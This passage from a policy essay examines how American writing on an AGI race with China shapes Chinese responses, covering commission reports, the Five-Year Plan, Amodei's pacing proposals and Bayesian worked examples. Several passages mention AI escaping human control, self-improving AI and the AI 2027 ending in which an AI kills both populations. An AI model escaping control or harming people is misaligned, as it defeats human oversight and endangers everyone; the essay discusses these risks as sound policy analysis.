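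The essays may still have influenced Chinese policy. Internal reports to the leadership are secret, and the people who drafted the Five-Year Plan have not explained publicly why they included AGI. A thorough search of ministry and local documents might find traces of the essays' arguments that are absent from the national plans. Interviewing the drafters would be better, though they might be reluctant to credit an American.

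It may also be too early to tell. About 16 months passed between AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and the national AI plan, and a response to *Situational Awareness* at that pace would have come by October 2025. But Reagan's speech took three years to lead to the scientists' letter, and at that pace the response would come in mid-2027. The full story could take longer to emerge, as one of the main Chinese books that Kulacki and Lewis use for the debate over SDI came out in 2005, 19 years after Deng approved the programme.

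## How claims about China feed back into the American debate

American alarm about a race can sustain itself only if Americans later take China's actions as proof that they were right to worry. In a full loop, an American text or policy prompts a Chinese response, and people in Washington cite that response as evidence of a race and then do something that alarms Beijing again. Beijing's part in this loop is poorly documented, but Washington's is easier to follow because commissioners, companies and commentators argue in public.

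### The evidence in the commission's report

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, puts the commission's call for an AGI programme at the front, but its AI section, about 26 pages long, never mentions AGI. The commission writes that China wants to lead the world in AI and is having "mixed success". It cites an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and a remark by Alibaba's chairman that Chinese companies were at least two years behind in developing AI.

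The commission's evidence on military AI is more concrete. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI, most often for autonomous vehicles. The commission warned that this was a dated snapshot. Buying autonomous vehicles also doesn't show that the military is interested in AGI.

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, went further than the report. He told the Reuters journalists Martina and Tong (2024) that "China is racing towards AGI". They noted that he was also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, a short news summary, then strengthened the claim by saying that Helberg highlighted China's "rapid advancements in AGI", as if China had already made some progress towards it.

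Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind Obsolete, challenged Helberg the same day. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the commission's recommendation that America race to build it. He asked why, if there was solid evidence of a Chinese race, the report did not include it. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment. Lovely also objected that Reuters had printed the claim that China was rushing to build AGI unchallenged, in a story that far more people would read than the report. He did not claim to know that it was false.

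He also looked at China's 2017 AI plan, which Americans often cite as proof of its ambitions. The plan's target for 2030 was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion by Lovely's conversion. A market forecast for China that year was $155 billion, so he concluded that Beijing was aiming for ordinary industrial growth. But a government could set a modest sales target and still pay for AGI research.

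Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, which is a company, "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew AI well had checked the chapter, but they do not show that the commission was wrong about China.

Lovely compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens, but by then the claim had helped to justify a large military build-up. Intelligence agencies could settle that argument by counting missiles, but a government's intention to build AGI is much harder to observe.

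### The argument for not waiting

The commissioners' case does not depend on proof that China is racing. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the AGI project, told Axios he had urged his colleagues not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them that China was further ahead than they had thought. This suggests that the recommendation was not based on a secret finding. The recommendation is a reasonable precaution if a lead in AGI could be decisive, because a government that waited for certainty might act too late. According to The Washington Times (2025), Kuiken estimated the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. American technology companies spend far more than that on AI in a single year.

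The argument is weak because it leaves out how China might respond. Kuiken dismissed the fear that an American programme would set off an arms race, on the grounds that "there basically is one going on right now in the AI space". That reasoning holds only if China was already in a race to AGI, which the commission had not shown.

Kuiken's main example was the sudden success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. He said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain", and that Americans should assume this "at all times". DeepSeek is an odd example of concealment, since it published its model for anyone to download. It seems to have surprised Beijing too, as Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government knew much about the company's innovations before it became famous.

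Americans used DeepSeek's success to argue for different policies. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" as the administration considered tighter export controls. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's success showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Washington banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that April, though DeepSeek may not have been the reason. A Chinese success can thus lead to American measures that Beijing finds threatening, even if nobody in the Chinese government has mentioned AGI.

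### Who gains from the race story

Transformer describes how companies have used the race to ask for money, contracts and lighter regulation. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

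The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Two months after the advertisement, Wang co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against a Manhattan Project for AGI because of how China would react.

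Other companies have cited the race to argue against regulation. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal.

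The interests of policy groups are harder to identify. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded CSET and RAND, two research institutes that helped to shape the Biden administration's thinking. It also supported a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The publication Transformer discloses that the foundation is its main funder. A foundation makes no profit from a race, but its staff may favour policies that fit their view of AGI.

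A claim can be true even if it benefits the people making it, and Transformer accepts that some people who promote the story believe it. But Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to withhold chips, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them. When companies can use the same premise to defend whatever suits them, their agreement on it is poor evidence that it is true.

### Where the concern is justified

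The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said openly that they want AGI, which is better evidence for worrying about China than Helberg's remark. Transformer replies that their spending is small by American standards. Zhipu, for example, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Yet Chinese companies have stayed within months of the best American models, so spending may be a poor guide to how far behind they are.

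Batteries are a good reason for Americans to take even dry Chinese plans seriously. The State Council made electric vehicles and batteries a strategic priority in 2010. The commission cites an estimate that government support for the industry totaled at least $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023. By 2022, China's largest producers had 77% of the world's battery-making capacity, and the United States had 6%.

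Other Chinese priorities have gone less well. The commission also quotes researchers who found that most of the state's "guidance funds", which steer public and private money into favoured industries, fall short of their ambitions. A mention in a government plan is therefore a reason to watch for money and results. The battery industry also had production targets and subsidies from early on, and Beijing has announced nothing similar for AGI.

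### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 included a half-sentence promise to "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能, which gave Americans new wording to interpret. A user of the forum LessWrong posted the Chinese text and a translation under the headline *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

The poster left "explore" and "paths" out of the headline, which turned a promise to look for ways to reach general artificial intelligence into a commitment to build it. The headline also used "AGI" where the translation below it used the vaguer term "general artificial intelligence". Anyone who read the whole post could see the difference, but someone who saw only the headline would probably think Beijing had joined the race.

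The poster thought half a sentence in a 140-page document was very little for the most important invention in history, and inferred that the drafters probably did not understand it. The poster concluded that the mention was "concerning nonetheless". But the drafters may have written so little because AGI was a low priority for them, which would be a reason for Americans to worry less.

A commenter objected that the Chinese phrase had appeared in AI plans since 2017 and was better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The poster agreed that this changed things, but soon relayed a counterargument from the source of the tip, who said that a five-year plan, unlike the 2017 document, sets priorities that usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders. The plan would therefore commit state resources, and more concrete policies should follow within months. The reply was that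 the phrase was ambiguous and that a machine translation could not settle its meaning.

The prediction of more concrete policies was useful because readers could check it. It has not held up well so far, since the priorities national officials announced later in 2026 were mainly about applications.

Professional analysts were more careful. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) said the phrase mattered to American readers because policymakers in Washington were still arguing about Beijing's aims. Kendra Schaefer, the firm's head of technology research, then wrote that the word "exploring" suggested Beijing was not convinced that scaling up current models was the only route to more general AI. She thought Beijing might also be reluctant to base a national strategy on a contested idea.

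Even readers who thought the plan was mainly about spreading AI through the economy did not necessarily find it reassuring. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* reads the plan this way but still tells American and European decision-makers to treat its signals as "warnings and calls to action". In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa pointed to military metaphors in the plan such as "storm heavily fortified positions". None of these reactions shows that an American official changed a policy because of the phrase about AGI.

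The plan's call for "extraordinary measures" on self-reliance is a clearer example of a loop. An article in Study Times, the official journal of the Central Party School, explained the phrase by citing foreign programmes that it said used unconventional means to compete for industrial dominance. These included America's CHIPS and Science Act and "Project Genesis", presumably Trump's Genesis Mission. Schaefer, who describes the article for Trivium China, took it as encouragement for Chinese officials to move faster, and she expects more friction with the West. A Party journal thus used American programmes to justify Chinese measures, and a consultancy then warned its clients about the consequences. But both arguments were about industrial policy and didn't rely on AGI.

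### Why Chinese restraint rarely counts

An American who already believes in the race can explain Chinese restraint as deception, and treat a Chinese scientist's call for caution as further evidence of China's ambition. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, responded that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

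Americans can also read Chinese restraint as weakness. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the U.S.-China commission, Luong (2026) calls it "an open question" whether China spreads AI widely because it prefers to or because it lacks chips. If the reason is a lack of chips, Americans have an argument for keeping the export controls. But while the controls last, Americans cannot see what China would do with plenty of chips, which would be the best test of that explanation.

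Luong's paper also shows that when the evidence for a race to AGI turns out to be weak, a warning about a different race can take its place. Sixteen months after the commission called for a race to AGI, she told its readers that Beijing is pursuing goals such as more productive factories, not trying to rival the human mind. She reports that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025. China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, although another estimate for China was $98 billion. She still warned that Americans might lose "the race to a global user base", and that chip controls are not well suited to stopping China from gaining an advantage through data from its factories. She may well be right, but a Manhattan Project for AGI would do little to win the race she describes.

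People who count only the evidence for a race will overestimate how likely it is. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an analyst puts the chance of a Chinese crash programme for AGI at 30%, and thinks that a major Chinese document has a 60% chance of mentioning AGI if the programme exists and 40% if it does not. A document that mentions AGI should raise the estimate to 39%, and one that leaves it out should lower it to 22%. After six such documents, three of which mention AGI, the analyst should be back at 30%. An analyst who assumes that China hides its best work, and so ignores the three that leave AGI out, will end up at 59%.

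Chinese analysts can also discount reassuring evidence. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue, for instance, interpreted both America's refusal to sell chips and its decision to sell them as hostile. If analysts in both countries do this, each government can come to see the other as increasingly hostile even when neither does anything new.

### Evidence that should change minds

Deciding in advance what would count as evidence on each side would avoid this error. The clearest sign that China is racing to AGI would be the government moving computing power from ordinary users to one or two laboratories for very large training runs. Transformer describes centralised computing power as necessary for any serious state-led effort to build AGI, and reports no concerted move towards it. The Five-Year Plan does call for a national computing network, but Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that its purpose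 is to send work to underused data centres. A budget or deadline for AGI would also be strong evidence, as would a rule tying officials' promotions to progress towards it.

Evidence against a race would be most convincing if it involved a sacrifice by Beijing. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval to buy them. Graylin wrote in 2026 that remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested Nvidia had not yet sold any there. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would probably have let its companies buy every chip they could.

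A sceptic could answer that Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers to win a longer race, and that Chinese companies were still using Nvidia chips abroad. The missing sales are therefore good evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI, but much weaker evidence about what Beijing will want in the 2030s. Beijing's actions once it has plenty of its own chips will be a better guide to that.

New evidence might still come too late to stop an American programme. In a reply that Obsolete republished, Gwern points out that the Manhattan Project lost its original purpose once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. The Americans built the bomb anyway, which in Gwern's view ensured that other countries, above all the Soviet Union, would want one too. (Soviet work on a bomb had in fact begun during the war.)

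## Whether the same writings can also make a race less likely

A self-defeating prophecy is a warning that prevents what it predicts. If a radio station forecasts a motorway traffic jam, so many drivers may take other roads that the jam never forms. Some of the American texts could have this effect, because they predict a disaster that neither government wants. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills both Chinese and Americans, so a Chinese leader who believed this could happen would have a strong reason to avoid the race.

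A successful warning about a race is hard to recognise. If no race takes place, the warning may have helped to prevent it or may just have been wrong.

The more hawkish texts contain a similar warning. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the risks are greatest when democracies and their rivals are "locked in a tight race". He also admits that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants limits on AI, cites this admission in arguing against him. It says Washington may do better to seek international limits if an American race might kill everyone. Aschenbrenner instead wants a longer American lead, which a Chinese reader could find threatening even while accepting his warning.

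The worked example shows when such a warning would hold Beijing back. Beijing races when it puts the chance of an American race, *p*, above 1/3. Suppose it learns that a two-sided race might end with nobody in control of the AI, and so values a two-sided race at 1 instead of 2. Racing is then worth 3 − 2*p* and holding back is still worth 4 − 4*p*, so Beijing races only if *p* is above 1/2. The text that raised its estimate to 0.43 would no longer be enough to make it race.

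Warnings that AI could escape control can discourage China from racing only if Beijing thinks its own restraint would reduce the danger. If Beijing expects an American AI to escape control whether or not China races, racing and holding back both look worse by the same amount, and its choice does not change. It would, however, have more reason to want an agreement that also stopped the Americans.

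### What Chinese developers learn from the essays

The AI Frontiers study gives two reasons to be hopeful about the spread of these texts. Chinese developers who have read about loss of control are less likely to build advanced AI without knowing of the danger, and experts at official and unofficial talks can skip the basic explanations and move on to what governments should do. The study quotes a Zhihu user who compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car has already gone over a cliff. But it gives no example of a developer who changed a project, or of a meeting that went faster, because of an essay. It claims only "a baseline awareness of AI risk" and does not predict that Chinese systems will be safe.

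At least one reader took note of the danger as well as the speed of AI progress, though others might notice only the speed. In August 2026 Yu, a columnist for Sina Finance, used *Situational Awareness* to argue that AGI would probably arrive before 2030 and that AI could then do ten years of research in one year or less. Yu began the column with the risk of human extinction and also wrote that safety measures were lagging badly behind.

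Chinese AI companies seem to have taken up the idea of rapid progress more eagerly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that company leaders talk openly about AI that improves itself. These leaders seem to jacquesthibs to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may not think the essayists' worst warnings apply to what they are building.

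Developers who accept the warnings may leave the safety work to others. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. A company with that plan could believe the danger is real and still see no reason to slow down.

Chinese scientists were also worried about AI long before 2024, so the recent essays did not introduce such worries, though they may have brought them to a larger audience. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces the views of three of these scientists. Huang Tiejun, now chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that could improve itself, and was unsure whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six co-authors published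 a paper on the security risks of AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

Huang's 2021 paper is also a reason to doubt that shared terms make talks much easier. Its list of dangers resembles earlier Western ones, but Logogram's author points out that the paper uses "consciousness" in one place to mean something like the ability to learn and in another to mean a quality that helps AI escape human control. So two experts could agree that "conscious" AI is dangerous while thinking of different machines.

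Chinese officials have become more concerned too, though the essays may have had little to do with it. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says officials were responding largely to the technology itself, and partly to groups within China that promoted the subject. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The American essays also use the idea of an intelligence explosion, but the idea is decades older than they are.

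The cuts in Chinese media coverage weaken the self-defeating effect in particular. In *AI 2027*, the Americans keep using an AI they cannot trust, in large part because the two countries fear each other. A summary that leaves out China can still include the warning that AI may escape human control, but it makes the disaster look like an engineering failure, so the obvious remedy is better engineering rather than an agreement with Washington. The same cuts also remove much of what might make a Chinese reader feel threatened, so the shortened versions probably do less either to encourage a race or to prevent one.

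### Chinese reactions to the calls to slow down

In 2026 Americans in the AI industry went beyond warnings and asked for slower development. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. It is unclear how Chinese analysts received the letter. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed "Pacing the Frontier" among the subjects of its 23 September issue, but Dario Amodei had by then used the phrase for his own proposal, so the listing may refer to that instead.

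On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He wrote that the steps could all be taken without sacrificing the American lead. The proposal drew a quick and hostile response.

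Amodei acknowledged that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. He wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and he asked for action against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

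Two Chinese ministries rejected Amodei's essay within days. Asked about it on 14 September, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan points out that Amodei was writing on his own blog, although the ministry responded as if he spoke for the American government. A ministry may find it useful to treat the two as the same, even though specialists like Cai Cuihong know the difference.

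The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb China's AI. In the editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the newspaper also used the vocabulary of AI safety against the essay, arguing that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". So Chinese and American writers can share a vocabulary, as AI Frontiers hoped, but use it to accuse each other.

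Three Chinese researchers interviewed by the Global Times were also critical. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Even Xiao, who argues for cooperation in her own essays, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. A state newspaper chooses whom it quotes, so these comments do not show what most Chinese experts think. But Fudan University's AI governance centre also found that the proposals in one of Amodei's policy essays closely matched Anthropic's commercial interests.

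Only days before its editorial, the Global Times reported as foreign news that researchers at Anthropic feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report had none of the editorial's hostility. Guangming Online republished it on 10 September under a headline about a "doomsday warning", and David Cowhig's translation blog has an English version. Amodei's essay came from the same company and described the same danger, but it also asked Washington to restrict China. This suggests that the proposed restrictions provoked the hostility more than the talk of danger did, although news reports often differ in tone from editorials anyway.

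Chinese critics therefore mostly read the September proposal as a way to hold China back. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had already described Americans as acting out of weakness, but it was about a different Anthropic paper. None of the critics seems to have asked whether Amodei might be sincere about the danger and also want to hold China back. His essay fits that explanation well, since he thinks AI is dangerous and would be more dangerous if China led.

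The critics' suspicion has a reasonable basis. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would stay ahead, and with the chip controls in place its lead might grow. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei could answer that a lead gives American companies time to be careful. But Beijing would then have to rely on American restraint, and some Chinese analysts are suspicious even when American companies show it. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected users, an article in China-US Focus described the result as an escalation of "technological containment".

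Chinese experts had been more hopeful in May 2026, when the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Concordia AI summed up their reaction as "cautiously optimistic", although the agreement committed neither side to slowing down. The experts may have trusted American motives enough to think talks were worth holding, but people also negotiate with rivals they distrust.

The September summit between Trump and Xi, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, did not produce a pause. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) reports that the governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. The Center for American Progress quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, before Amodei had published his plan, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't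 pause." Beijing's later rejection of the plan gave Bessent's argument some support, but the US government did not want a pause either.

Channing Lee, who wrote the account of the summit, thinks the Chinese debate is mainly about control and speed. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with hostile forces using fake videos to stir up unrest, and he proposed stronger Party leadership, closer monitoring and more domestic technology. A foreign essay about AI escaping human control could persuade someone like Chen that AI is dangerous without persuading him to slow its development.

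In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American laws that would include a speed limit on self-improving AI. Amodei still wanted to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. It is unclear how Chinese analysts received this essay. A law that slowed American laboratories would be better evidence of restraint than either essay. In the worked example, such a law would lower Beijing's estimate of the probability that the United States is racing from 0.43 back to 0.2, if the law were a third as likely to exist when the country is racing as when it is not.

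### What authors of scenarios could do

Authors who want their warnings to prevent a race could start by consulting people who study China. Thompson writes that people in the AI industry often tell him "I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defend a strategy that depends on China. Sheehan told him that Americans fit every new event into a story about AGI, while China's political leaders do not. A scenario writer unaware of this might assume that Beijing sees each new model as a step toward AGI. Specialists inside China would be especially useful, even if they cannot say everything they think.

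A scenario could also give China more than one plausible course. In both endings of *AI 2027*, China has already nationalised its AI research and stolen the American model. In other branches, China might follow a few months behind and concentrate on using AI in factories, or propose a treaty before it falls far behind. Giving each branch a probability would make it harder for readers in either country to treat the most alarming one as the forecast.

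Separating forecasts from recommendations would also help. The AI Futures Project did this when it published Plan A more than a year after *AI 2027*. Anthropic's "2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership", from May 2026, combines the two. Its summary begins with the claim that democracies must lead in AI, and in one of its scenarios the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and sets the rules. Science and Technology Daily reasonably treated the paper as advice to Washington on slowing China. A Chinese analyst who sees a forecast used to support such advice has good reason to discount the forecast as well as the advice.

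One objection is that an author who softens a forecast because of its likely effects is no longer honest. Suppose an author thinks there is a 60% chance that China will start a crash programme for AGI, but publishes 30% to avoid provoking one. American officials who relied on that number would prepare too little. If readers found out, they would distrust the author's later forecasts, including the warnings about loss of control.

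The objection is right that authors should not change their estimates, but the suggestions above do not require that. If an author thinks China might take any of three courses, describing all three is more honest than describing only the most dramatic one. An author who is confident that China will race should say so, even if the Chinese government is reading.

When a forecast may change what it predicts, an author can give one probability of a race if the two governments carry on as they are and another if both take the warning seriously. This would show readers what the author thinks they can still change. It would also make the forecast harder to check, because only one of the two conditions can come true.
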